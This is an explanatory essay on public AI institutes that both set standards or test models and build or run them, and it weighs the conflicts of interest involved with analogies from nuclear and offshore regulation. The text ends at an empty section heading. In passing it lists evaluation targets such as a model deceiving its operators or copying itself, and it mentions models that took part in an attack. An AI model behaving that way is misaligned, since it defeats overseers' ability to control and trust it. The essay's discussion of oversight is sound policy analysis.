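# Public institutions that both set AI standards and build or run AI models: how to organise them and keep their testing independent

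## What the roles are: setting standards, testing, building and running models

An AI institute is a government-backed technical body that evaluates advanced AI models, the trained programs behind services such as ChatGPT. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, and other governments soon followed. Britain's is the AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. The American institute has changed its name twice and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal laboratory that maintains the country's reference measurements. Many AI institutes also help write AI standards. Some other public bodies train their own models, or run models for officials and citizens.

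An institution has a double role if it sets standards for AI models or judges them, and also builds or runs models. Eventually it will have to judge something it made or runs itself. Whether it can do so fairly depends on which jobs it holds. People use the names of these jobs loosely ("testing" can mean inventing a test, trying out a model or certifying a product), so it helps to distinguish them first.

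### One model, eight jobs

Take an invented language model, Larch, and an invented company, Aldine, that hopes to sell it.

Suppose Aldine has investors, but a public research council also gives it a grant and time on a national supercomputer to build Larch. The council's role is funding a model. It picks Aldine from many applicants and checks how the company spends the money. It does not design anything, but it now has some interest in Larch turning out well.

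Aldine's engineers then build the model by gathering text, training the model on it and correcting the model's behaviour. Training means adjusting billions of internal numbers, called weights, until the model's output is good enough. Public laboratories can build models too.

Aldine wants to know how much Larch could help a beginner carry out a dangerous biological procedure. Specialists call this extra help "uplift". The result depends on whom the testers recruit, how long the recruits have and what the comparison group may look up, so two competent teams can test the same model and disagree. Resolving such differences is the job of a measurement institute, a public laboratory that maintains a country's reference measurements and test methods, such as NIST in the United States or the National Physical Laboratory (NPL) in Britain. AI has no equivalent of a reference kilogram, so maintaining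 measurement methods for it mostly means working on protocols, statistics and shared sets of test questions. NIST's draft on practices for evaluating uplift is open for public comment until 22 February 2027. NIST has also published an argument that evaluations of language models are statistically sounder when evaluators use an explicit model to analyse their results.

A standard is a published specification of how something should be made, measured or managed. It is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. Kore and Dhawan's *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes* lists five types, covering terminology, management processes, measurement, product testing and performance, and interfaces between systems. For Larch, a terminology standard might define "agent", a process standard might tell Aldine to keep a log of incidents, and a measurement standard might set the uplift protocol.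 Most standards come from committees in which companies have a lot of influence, and public bodies often help rather than dictate. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre works with NIST staff to "assist industry to develop voluntary standards".

Some weeks before release, Aldine lets an AI institute try Larch. Evaluation is testing a model to find out what it can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), AISI's founding paper, gives a fair idea of what the testers look for:

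- abilities that would help an attacker, for instance in hacking or chemistry;
- abilities that could worsen harms to society, such as manipulation or discrimination;
- weaknesses in the safeguards and in the system's security;
- signs that people could lose control of the system, such as an ability to deceive its operators or copy itself.

There is no pass mark, and the founding paper disclaims any aim of declaring a system "safe" and any responsibility for release decisions. Aldine reads the findings and decides for itself.

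A hospital group will buy Larch only with proof that it meets a standard for medical software. Getting that proof takes conformity assessment, which means checking a product or organisation against a standard or legal requirement by testing, inspection or certification. Conformity assessment may use the same laboratory equipment and even the same test questions as an evaluation, but it needs a written requirement to start, and it ends in a yes or a no. An evaluator may report a new weakness without knowing how serious it is, but an inspector must decide whether the requirement is met.

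Regulating is a separate role: a regulator makes or enforces binding rules, and could fine Aldine or order it to withdraw Larch. A government can do a great deal of testing without regulating. Under Executive Order 14409 (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026), the director of the National Security Agency decides, with the help of classified tests of hacking ability, whether a model is a "covered frontier model". Developers may then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the model to other trusted partners. The order authorises no mandatory licence or permit, so Aldine could refuse access and still release Larch.

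Finally, a ministry installs Larch on its own servers for its staff. The ministry is now running a model, which means keeping it available, protecting the data that people type into it and deciding when to replace it. The ministry did not build Larch, but thousands of staff depend on it and will complain if it disappears. In Washington, two separate bodies share the equivalent work. According to NIST, CAISI has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which handles much of the federal government's purchasing, to support evaluation when the government buys AI for its USAi service.

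In the story of Larch, each job has a separate holder, except that Aldine also runs its own checks. Real institutions combine these jobs. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), a web page revised in September 2026, lists research and development, testing and evaluation, guidelines and standards, and the application of best practices as the work of one measurement institute. NIST (2026) also announced in August that it was joining the Genesis Mission, a national AI programme, through its centres for AI in manufacturing and in critical infrastructure. Some people want to combine more of them. FAS's *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda*, a proposal from the Federation of American Scientists, describes a new contractor-run federal laboratory that would both advance the science of AI and keep the United States ahead in international standards.

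A troublesome double role would arise in this example if the laboratory that maintains the uplift protocol also trained Larch. Its evaluators would then be doing self-review, judging work that their own organisation produced.

### A ladder of model work

Institutions build and run AI models to different degrees. A team that downloads somebody else's model for a week of tests and a team that trains a national model from scratch both "work with models", but that phrase leaves out most of what an overseer would want to know. A scale with four levels, ranked by how much the institution has made or has to answer for, is more useful.

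At the lowest level of involvement, testers run other people's models to test them. They use the developer's own service or, if the developer has published the weights, load the model onto their own computers. The AI Security Institute (AISI) did this kind of testing when it compared the hacking abilities of open-weight and closed models. It found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as leading closed models from four to seven months earlier. Such testing takes engineers, hardware and a fair amount of supporting software, but AISI had not built either model or supplied it to officials for their daily work.

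At the next level up, researchers fine-tune small models, which means training an existing model a little further on chosen data. They might do so to learn whether a safeguard survives the extra training, or whether a model can hide an ability they have deliberately given it. The British founding paper anticipated tools for fine-tuning systems securely on sensitive data. Small models that a laboratory builds for a narrow research purpose belong at about this level too. For example, NIST reports that a team it led created a model that finds safe evacuation routes on a single-storey floor plan during a fire. The institution now has a model of its own, but usually nobody outside the project depends on it.

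Hosting a model as a service for government is a big step for an institution, even though it can be technically easier than fine-tuning because the host may not change the weights at all. The institution acquires users, a budget line and a reputation for reliability. If its evaluators then find a serious fault in the model, acting on the finding means interrupting a service their own colleagues run.

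The highest level of involvement is training a national foundation model, a large general-purpose model that other people adapt for their own uses. The institution chooses the data, secures the computing power, often over years, and releases the model under its own name. Ministers may well have announced the model before it works.

The ladder is a way to judge how much any public tester would have to lose from a bad result. Institutions don't necessarily move up it in order, since one can be on the third rung without ever having been on the second, and many hosts will never train a model.

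### Independent of whom?

A testing body is independent if it can choose its tests, reach its findings and publish them without pressure. Calling a body independent means little without saying whose pressure it is free from.

By independence, most people mean independence from companies. The institute shows it by publishing a damaging result about Larch even though Aldine could refuse it access to the next model. The British founding paper promised evaluations "independent of commercial pressures", on the ground that most testing of the most advanced models took place inside the companies that made them, where outsiders could not verify it.

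Independence from ministers means that the institute would publish the same result even in the week when a minister is opening Aldine's new data centre. A body can be independent of companies and still answer closely to politicians. CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that the American centre's earlier agreements with developers were renegotiated to fit directives from the Secretary of Commerce. In Britain, the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced that Leung would also be security adviser to the AI Taskforce, the unit that drives the government's AI strategy. Both cases show that the testers work close to people with a policy to promote, though neither shows that anyone tried to influence a finding.

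An evaluation team is independent of the builders in its own organisation if it can report that their model failed and the head of the model programme cannot edit the report. This kind of independence gets less attention because the problem arises only once an institution builds something. Colleagues who run or promote AI can put milder pressure on testers. When the British government turned its AI taskforce into AISI in 2023, it gave AISI the testing, while the science ministry's policy staff kept the jobs of finding public-sector uses for AI and strengthening British AI capability (Markson, *Government AI taskforce to become an institute*, 2023). The government later moved AISI, AI strategy and public-sector adoption together into the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government (Cabinet Office, *Machinery of Government changes*, 2026).

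### How the institutes spread, and how their names changed

Britain set up its taskforce in April 2023. That November, it hosted an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park and announced its AI safety institute, and the United States announced its own. Japan followed in early 2024. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, a brief from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes all three as technical government bodies with a mandate limited to the safety of advanced AI and no regulatory powers. According to the brief, their work centred on evaluation, but they also did research, contributed to standards and connected governments, companies and the public.

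Governments found the pattern attractive partly because an institute without powers needs no new AI law, and companies could let it in without risking a fine. The institutes were also part of the state, and the British founding paper held that only governments could run evaluations touching national security, since those require very sensitive knowledge. However, the institutes could get access to unreleased models only with the companies' consent.

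Britain and the United States created new bodies, but some countries that followed gave the task to an existing one, according to *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, a 2024 comparison by the European think tank CFG. Singapore used a digital trust centre dating from 2022. France paired Inria, its national computer science institute, with LNE, its metrology and testing laboratory. The European Union gave the task to its AI Office, the only body in the comparison with powers to regulate. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, governments launched an international network of institutes, which first met in San Francisco that November. By early 2025, Kore and Dhawan had described a second wave that included India, Canada, Germany, Brazil and Israel.

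In February 2025 Peter Kyle, the British technology secretary, replaced "Safety" with "Security" in AISI's name. Kyle (2025) told the chair of a parliamentary committee that "Security" better reflected the institute's focus on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks and fraud. The UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, also announced a new team on criminal misuse and an agreement with the AI company Anthropic on economic growth. Kore and Dhawan recount that bias and freedom of speech were dropped from the institute's remit, and that "societal impacts" became "societal resilience" on its public pages.

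The United States made a sharper turn in June 2025, when Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick converted the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), promising that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". The US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) made the centre industry's main point of contact in government for testing. It kept voluntary agreements with developers and evaluations of dangerous capabilities, but narrowed the evaluations to "demonstrable risks". It also gave the centre work that a neutral laboratory would not ordinarily do, such as assessing rival countries' AI systems and guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad. A March presentation by NIST (2026) put the spread and adoption of AI throughout the American economy first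 among the centre's areas of focus.

Under its latest name, CAISSI, the centre has almost word for word the same mission list as in 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI". The change follows an order President Trump signed on 29 September 2026 to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The new term covers exactly what American law already defines as AI (Stanciuc, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, 2026), though the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents the change as the opening of an "era of super intelligence". The international network also has a new name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science, which describes what its members do but not for what purpose.

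## Deciding whether one body should hold both roles

Suppose a government wants a public model, Rowan, and also wants somebody to judge Rowan alongside commercial models such as Aldine's Larch. It can arrange this in at least four ways:

- One public body builds Rowan, helps write the standards and tests both models.
- Two public bodies divide the work. A laboratory builds Rowan and a separate institute tests it.
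- A public institute does the testing, and the government pays a company or a university to build Rowan.
- A public agency licenses private organisations, and they do the testing.

Only the single body reviews its own work, but the other arrangements can also create conflicts of interest. Two public bodies may answer to the same minister, who has already announced Rowan's launch. An institute that helped choose the contractor will be reluctant to report that the contractor failed. Licensing is the least familiar of these arrangements, and American legislators spent much of 2026 on it.

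### Licensing private verifiers

In September 2026 California passed SB 813, the first general framework of this kind in the United States. It gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to publish criteria for "independent verification organisations", auditors that the agency recognises as expert in assessing the risks of AI models. According to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the agency must consider whether a verifier has competent staff and is free of control by the company it assesses. The company may pay the verifier at market rates, as long as the payment does not depend on the result. The agency must also write procedures for suspending verifiers over conflicts of interest, false statements or lapses in cybersecurity.

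The law does not require developers to hire a verifier, though Jerry McNerney, the senator who wrote it, called it a landmark in a California State Senate press release. If somebody later sues a developer over harm from a model, the audit counts as relevant evidence but does not settle the case. Legislators had considered a stronger version, with a new state commission and verifiers that would certify models, according to an analysis by the California Legislature.

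Other states have chosen differently, as *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) shows. From 2028, Illinois will require large developers of the most advanced ("frontier") models to have an annual outside audit, but its law names no body to approve the auditors. Connecticut is running a pilot with up to five approved verifiers, and Virginia has only ordered a study.

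In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. Under the draft, the federal AI centre, then still called CAISI, would license verifiers to audit frontier models twice a year for catastrophic risks. The draft would also override state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In July, its sponsors drew a narrower bill from it, the FRONTIER Act, as Baeza Garcia reported in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026). Under that bill, the Department of Commerce would license the verifiers and the centre would develop evaluation frameworks. Larger developers would have greater duties, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

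Neither proposal is law. Saxena reported in mid-September that no AI bill had reached the House floor (*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, has since published a framework that would give the federal government its own testing role (Roll Call, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026).

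Licensing private verifiers spares the government from testing models itself, but the verifiers may depend heavily on the companies they judge. METR, a private evaluation group, investigated an attack on the model-sharing site Hugging Face in which OpenAI's models took part. The investigation used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI supplied free, according to the California State Senate's *California is deciding who may verify AI*. METR also did the work with a model from the same family as the attacker. It could hardly have done the same work against OpenAI's wishes, though none of this shows that it went easy on the company. Kalkar and colleagues add that there are few qualified evaluators and that this group overlaps heavily with the staff of frontier companies.

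Licensing also does not remove the double role if the licensing body builds models. Suppose NIST trained Rowan while its AI centre licensed the verifiers. A verifier that judged Rowan harshly would be criticising the organisation that could take away its licence. Kalkar and colleagues want an outside body to approve verifiers because a verifier cannot credibly certify itself, and the same reasoning counts against a licensing body that has its own model.

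### The case for combining

The most developed argument for giving one body both roles comes from a 1946 report on nuclear policy, usually called the Acheson–Lilienthal report. In January of that year, a State Department committee under Dean Acheson asked five consultants how to prevent countries from secretly making atomic bombs. David Lilienthal, head of a federal power agency, chaired the consultants, who included the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer.

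Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946), in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, unanimously rejected the plan that most people then had in mind, in which countries would promise not to build bombs and international inspectors would check. Their main reason was rivalry between nations, but they also doubted that a body that only inspected could do the job.

One problem was that inspectors cannot sensibly search for a factory that works on a principle they have never heard of. The uranium separation plants of 1946 were enormous and used a great deal of power, but a later design might be smaller and use less. The inspecting agency therefore had to be "at least as inventive and at least as well informed" as anyone trying to evade it, and the consultants thought this was possible only if it did its own research and development.

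The other problem was staffing. A single plant might need 300 inspectors to audit accounts, check instruments and look for signs of bad faith. Barnard and colleagues thought the people good enough for this work would not want it, because it offered them a motive "pathetically inadequate to their immense and dreary task".

The Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed an international authority that would mine uranium, run the dangerous nuclear plants and research atomic explosives, and also police everyone else. Its monopoly would make policing easier, because if only the authority could lawfully mine uranium, any other mine would be a warning sign, whatever its owner said the uranium was for.

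The Soviet Union blocked the version that the United States took to the United Nations, so nobody found out whether the plan would work. Congress gave the US Atomic Energy Commission both roles and later split them. But the idea of a double mandate has survived. The literature review *International AI Institutions*, which covers 49 proposals for new AI bodies, leaves open whether AI needs a hybrid institution like the International Atomic Energy Agency.

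The points about knowledge and staff apply fairly well to AI, but the point about monopoly does not, because companies lawfully build most of the models that an AI institute has to test. The analogy also has a gap that matters more for Rowan. An authority that builds reactors may well be the best at finding somebody else's hidden reactor, but it won't necessarily be a good judge of its own.

For AI, the argument from knowledge is that experience building models helps people test them. When a model fails a test of hacking ability, the tester has to decide whether the model lacks the ability or the test failed to bring it out. Someone who has trained models has seen many misleading failures and will know what to try next. A public builder can also discover things that companies keep to themselves. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, note that the firms with the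 best inside knowledge do not always have a reason to share it, and give oil companies' research on climate change as an example.

The staffing argument is perhaps stronger for AI than it was for reactors, because a good engineer who is bored with testing can easily find a job at a company that builds models. If the country has few such engineers, two public bodies will also bid against each other for them.

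Sharing computers should save money too. A cluster bought for training has spare capacity between training runs, which testers could use instead of renting their own. The saving shrinks if both groups need the machines at the same time, as they probably will in the weeks before a launch.

A testing institute can get some of these benefits without a model like Rowan. Stein and colleagues advise AI institutes to build their expertise by carrying out audits, and researchers can learn a lot from fine-tuning small models. The case for combining the roles therefore has to rest on what researchers can learn only by building a large model, which is harder to establish than the general claim that people learn from building models.

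### The case against

A body that builds Rowan and then evaluates it has a reason to want a good result. Its testers can favour Rowan without lying, by choosing tests that suit it, describing a failure as a known limitation, or finishing an unfavourable report after the launch.

Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, report on a workshop where 22 experts discussed who should assess the risks of AI. One caveat raised there, which they call obvious, was that an organisation should not provide services to a developer and later audit it. The experts had outside advisers and auditors in mind, but the concern applies more strongly to an organisation that built the model, because it has a larger stake in the result than one that sold the developer advice.

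The same body would also judge Rowan's competitors, and it could treat them unfairly without meaning to. Its engineers would naturally write a measurement standard around the kind of model they know best, and Larch might then score badly because it is different. The body would also see Aldine's confidential material, and Aldine could not verify that the staff handled it properly, even if they did. Where access is voluntary, Aldine could refuse to lend an unreleased model to a competitor, and the body might then test Rowan thoroughly and Larch hardly at all.

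Testing could also be neglected because it is harder to measure than building. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained the mechanism in 1991, in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*. In a simple version of their model, a worker divides attention between two tasks, and how much the worker tires depends only on the total. The employer pays a separate rate for measured results on each task. If one rate is higher, the worker gains by moving all their attention to that task, so the employer gets both tasks done only if the rates are equal. If nobody can measure the second task, its rate has to be zero, and then any bonus for the first, however small, draws all the worker's attention away from the second.

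An employer who badly needs both tasks done may do best to pay a flat salary with no bonus and rely on people to do a reasonable amount of work anyway. If the employer can design the jobs, Holmström and Milgrom recommend putting the tasks that are hard to measure in one job, with weak incentives, and those that are easy to measure in another.

Success in building an AI model is easier to measure than success in testing one. Builders can point to a launch date, benchmark scores and the number of users. Testing is valuable when it finds flaws that would otherwise have gone unnoticed, but a short list of flaws may mean either a good model or careless testing. Public bodies seldom pay large bonuses, but budgets, promotions and a minister's praise can have the same effect. If this model of incentives applies, a government should either separate the two jobs or take care not to reward the launch.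 A minister who has promised Rowan by the spring will find it hard not to care about the launch date.

The result assumes that the two tasks compete for attention. It weakens if building also makes testers better at testing, as Barnard and colleagues believed about reactors. Much of the disagreement over combining the roles therefore depends on the factual question of whether the skill testers gain from building outweighs the testing time they lose. Nobody seems to have measured this for AI.

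Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort gave a different reason for splitting public bodies in *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (1999). In their model, a government regulates a firm without knowing the firm's true costs, and relies on regulators who may discover them. A regulator who learns that the firm could manage on less money can hide the evidence in return for a favour. To prevent such deals, the government has to reward honest regulators with more than the firm could offer, which is expensive. A single regulator who holds all the evidence knows how much the firm gains if it stays hidden. If two regulators each hold part of the evidence and neither knows what the other has found, a corrupt deal is harder to strike, and the government can prevent it more cheaply. Splitting the regulators has no benefit in the model if they are all honest.

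In a body that holds both roles, the building team takes the place of the firm, and the favour it offers testers might be a promotion or just freedom from conflict at work. But Laffont and Martimort consider dividing oversight between two overseers, rather than separating an overseer from a builder. Their argument therefore supports having two separate testers of Rowan more directly than it supports moving Rowan out of the institution.

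### How nine other industries divide the work

Stein and colleagues compared nine auditing regimes to work out which tests public bodies should themselves run on advanced AI. Eight are American, and the ninth is the European Union's oversight of large online platforms. For each, they asked who develops the audit, who collects the evidence and who judges it.

They then rated how critical each industry's audits are by scoring four factors as low, medium or high. They based harm to outsiders on Britain's National Risk Register, which estimates the likelihood and impact of disasters. They based uncertainty about the risk on the number of pages of international standards and the share of standards still in development. The cost of verification depended on how invasive the test procedure was, and the sensitivity of the information depended on the strictest secrecy rules that applied to it. If low,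 medium and high count as 1, 2 and 3, the industries' averages range from 1.5 to 2.5.

| Regime | Harm to outsiders | Uncertainty | Cost of verification | Sensitivity | Average | Steps the public body takes part in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear plant cybersecurity | high | medium | medium | high | 2.5 | all three |
| Aircraft certification | medium | medium | high | high | 2.5 | all three |
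| Medical software | high | medium | high | low | 2.25 | all three |
| Large online platforms (EU) | low | medium | medium | medium | 1.75 | all three |
| Defence contractor cybersecurity | medium | low | low | high | 1.75 | two |
| Power grid cybersecurity | high | low | low | high | 2.0 | developing the audit |
| Radio devices | low | low | medium | high | 1.75 | developing the audit |
| Company accounts | low | low | medium | medium | 1.5 | developing the audit |
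| Credit ratings of securities | low | medium | low | medium | 1.5 | developing the audit |

Public bodies do more of the work where the average is high, though the power grid is an exception. Stein and colleagues also found more public involvement in industries with a few large firms, where there are fewer audits to carry out.

They derived a three-step procedure from these cases. First, the government asks whether the audit is critical. If it is, a public body should do it or appoint a private auditor. A company should choose its own auditor only if the risks are well understood and the test is standardised. Second, the government asks who has, or could acquire, the staff, skills and access to do the audit efficiently. A large number of audits that need no sensitive information favours private firms. Third, the government chooses the type of auditor that fits the answers.

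For advanced AI, they conclude that public bodies should be directly involved in tests that look inside a model for dangerous abilities, such as help with weapons. Private auditors under public oversight could check companies' management and security, and could run standard benchmarks that need only the model's answers. (They also estimate that a public body might need hundreds of staff.)

The scores are less precise than they look in the table. Medical software and online platforms have the same reading from the risk register, a limited impact with a 1–5% chance, yet Stein and colleagues rate the harm as high for medical software and low for platforms. If they rated it low for medical software too, its average would fall to 1.75, the same as radio devices. Their ratings for advanced AI span nearly the whole scale. On the most reassuring assumptions it averages 1.5, like company accounts,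 and on the most worrying it averages 3, above nuclear plants.

Stein and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure whether any of the regimes work. They describe who does the auditing and, following an existing theory of governance, assume that a regime works well when the auditor's qualities fit the conditions of the industry. Mostly private auditing may work well for power grids, for example, or the industry may just have been lucky so far.

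They also assume that private companies develop advanced AI. The study counts public bodies as independent because they have no stake in the companies they audit. But a public body that built Rowan is like a company's internal auditor, which the study rates as the type of auditor that knows the product best and is least independent. If Rowan has dangerous abilities, the three-step procedure would rule out its builder as its judge, but would still recommend the same body as a judge of Larch.

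### Counting reported flaws

Invented numbers can illustrate the trade-off between a tester's skill and its honesty. Suppose two AI models, Rowan and Larch, each have 100 flaws. An outside tester finds and reports 60 in each. A body that also builds models finds 80 in each because its staff know where to look. It reports all 80 in Larch, but suppresses 30% of those it finds in its own model, Rowan. It therefore leaves out 24 of Rowan's flaws and reports 56.

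| Who tests | Reported in Rowan | Reported in Larch | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside tester for both | 60 | 60 | 120 |
| Builder-tester for both | 56 | 80 | 136 |
| Outside tester for Rowan, builder-tester for Larch | 60 | 80 | 140 |

The builder-tester does better than the outsider overall but worse on Rowan. The two would do equally well on Rowan if the builder-tester suppressed 25% of its findings, the value of s at which 80 × (1 − s) = 60. In general, this break-even share is one minus the ratio of the outsider's detection rate to the builder's. It falls quickly as the builder's advantage shrinks. If building raised the detection rate only to 65%, suppressing 8% of the findings would cancel the benefit.

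The best arrangement is to let an institution that builds models test everyone's models except its own. This makes use of its skill and avoids self-review, but it won't help if Aldine refuses to give a competitor access to Larch.

This count treats all flaws as equal. The findings that people most want to suppress are likely to be the serious ones, and a list of 56 minor flaws is less useful than a list of 60 that includes the dangerous ones. However, a builder that hides a flaw from the public may still repair it, which an outside tester cannot do. The example also leaves out false alarms, although a body with a rival product might be tempted to exaggerate Larch's faults. Finally, the builder-tester might fall short of its 80%, because the launch of Rowan could easily take its best people away from testing.

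The most awkward omission is that outsiders cannot see the suppression rate. Someone who reads that Rowan has 56 known flaws cannot tell whether the institute found 80 and hid 24, found 70 and hid 14, or found 56 and hid none. An overseer can therefore make little use of the 25% break-even rate until somebody else also tests Rowan.

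## What happened in other fields when one public body held both roles

For decades, governments have let agencies judge what they promote or run, and some of the results are on record. The US Atomic Energy Commission and the Minerals Management Service each promoted and policed the same industry, and Japan's nuclear regulator was part of a ministry that promoted nuclear power. Governments eventually abolished all three. The Federal Aviation Administration, the Federal Reserve and the European weather centre ECMWF still run services they also help to judge, so they are closer parallels to a body that builds the invented model Rowan and then tests it.

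### Nuclear power in the United States

In 1946 Congress gave the new Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) control of American nuclear weapons and research. A 1954 law allowed a civilian nuclear industry and required the AEC both to help companies build nuclear power stations and to license the stations and write their safety rules. The AEC also paid for research on early reactors, so its regulators sometimes judged designs that their colleagues had helped to develop.

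The AEC first tried to separate the roles internally. In 1961 it moved its regulatory staff out of the general manager's office and put them under a director of regulation, who reported directly to the commissioners. But the commissioners were still responsible for both jobs, so the people who settled disputes between the two sides also had a duty to help the industry grow.

In the 1960s, a growing number of critics thought the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had rules that were too weak on radiation, reactor safety, the choice of sites and the environment, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) own history. By 1974 even supporters of nuclear power wanted separate agencies to develop and regulate it, and Congress abolished the AEC. The NRC took over regulation in January 1975. Another agency took over development and became part of the Department of Energy in 1977. *Atomic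 Fission* (Wellock and Boyle, 2025) describes how the NRC and the department both survived attempts to dismantle them in the early 1980s.

NRC (2014) credits the split with making oversight of the industry credible, but the NRC is not a neutral judge because the split created it. In March 1979, four years after the split, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The AEC had issued its construction permit and the NRC its operating licence, so the reactor had been approved under both the old system and the new one.

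### Offshore drilling: split in 2011, merged again in 2026

The Department of the Interior created the Minerals Management Service (MMS) in 1982, after two older bureaus had failed to coordinate their offshore work and neglected royalty collection. The MMS sold drilling rights, issued permits, inspected rigs, enforced safety rules and collected the revenue. In April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling for BP in the Gulf of Mexico, exploded. Eleven people died, and more than four million barrels of oil escaped.

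Graham and Reilly (2011), who led the presidential commission on the Deepwater Horizon disaster, told Congress that the immediate causes were mistakes by BP, Halliburton and Transocean. The crew misjudged a pressure test that should have warned them that the well's cement seal had failed, but no federal rule said how to run that test or what counted as passing. In their account, the demand for lease revenue and the industry's wish for quick permits had often pushed the regulator, the Minerals Management Service (MMS), to put money and permits before safety. The agency was also short of funds and technical experts, which splitting it up would not fix.

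The MMS had a poor reputation well before the explosion. Newsday (2026) describes a 2008 report in which the department's inspector general found that employees had accepted gifts and steered contracts to favoured clients.

By October 2011 Interior had divided the work among separate bodies for leasing, safety and revenue. The commission had wanted a stronger safety authority, created by Congress and led by someone whose fixed term would run from one presidency into the next. Interior kept the safety bureau inside the department.

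The new bureau kept some of its predecessor's weaknesses. *Oil and Gas Management* (2016), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, found that the bureau still used accident investigation procedures from before the disaster and had no criteria for deciding when to warn a company and when to fine it. The bureau had also reversed one of its own safeguards. In 2011 it had made regional environmental staff report to a division chief at headquarters, so that their concerns would get proper weight. In February 2015 it put them back under the regional directors and did not explain why in its planning documents.

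In 2017, GAO added the restructuring of offshore oversight to its list of high-risk programmes. The bureau wrote the missing procedures in 2017 and 2018, and GAO later judged that it had met all the criteria for the restructuring, according to 10/12 Industry Report's *GAO cites BSEE improvements under Angelle*. The reorganisation had taken about 18 months, and the procedures took about six more years.

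In July 2026 the Trump administration recombined the leasing and safety bureaus into the Marine Minerals Administration. People who had investigated the regulators after the spill warned that the merger could weaken oversight (Stevenson, 2026, *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger*). Democratic legislators asked GAO to investigate whether Interior was "collapsing the firewall" between development and safety (Northey and Stevenson, 2026, *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization*). An association of offshore developers welcomed the merger, arguing that two overlapping agencies can cause delays and inconsistent decisions.

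The Department of the Interior's *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration*, the order that created the agency, argues that having two bureaus meant two sets of managers and computer systems for staff who often worked in the same places. The department also argues that reviews of the Deepwater Horizon disaster traced it mainly to the companies' operational failures, and that the safety rules it has written since then remain in force. The point about the companies is fair, but the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill also wrote that complacency had affected government as well as industry, and it called for fundamental reform of the regulator's structure.

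Revenue collection stays separate under the order. Christopher Carrigan, a public policy scholar who studied the MMS in a doctoral thesis and later a book, would probably think this matters less than separating leasing from safety. Carrigan (2012), in *Structured to Fail*, found that the MMS's revenue and offshore staff worked so separately that revenue collection does little to explain lax inspection. Leasing and safety staff had worked closely together, and he accepts that this made it possible for development to crowd out safety. But he thinks this happened mainly because politicians and the public wanted more oil. If he is right, the effect of the merger will depend largely on what political leaders ask for, and the order lists the administration's "energy dominance" policy among the new agency's priorities.

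*Trump’s head of offshore leasing leaving for Halliburton* (Patteson, 2026) reported in August 2026 that the agency's acting director was leaving for one of the companies the commission had blamed. Having a separate safety bureau would not stop officials from moving to the industry, so this departure is weak evidence about the merger.

The two American splits also differed in how easily a later government could reverse them. Congress divided the AEC by statute, and the division has lasted more than fifty years. A cabinet secretary divided the MMS by departmental order, and a later secretary needed only another order to merge two of the parts.

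### Japan's nuclear regulator

Japan's Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) did not itself promote nuclear power, but it was part of the economy ministry, which did. In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami led to meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi power plant. *Structured to Fail* (Carrigan, 2017) describes how critics blamed the close ties among power companies, regulators and politicians, and how Prime Minister Naoto Kan called for NISA to leave the ministry. Within about five months the government had announced a new agency under the environment ministry.

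The Nuclear Regulation Authority, which opened in September 2012, was more independent than the body first announced. Its five commissioners make their own decisions, although the authority sits within the environment ministry. In November 2024 it refused to let a reactor at Tsuruga restart because there might be an active fault underneath, its first such refusal under the rules it adopted after Fukushima.

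The separation may not be why Japan's nuclear regulation became stricter, because Japan had also rewritten its safety rules and the accident had turned much of the public against nuclear power. NISA might have become stricter too if it had survived. The case is still a useful warning about where a government puts its testers, because a body with no promotional duty of its own can come under pressure from the rest of its department. In Britain, the AI Security Institute now shares a department with the officials responsible for AI adoption.

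### Running air traffic control and overseeing it

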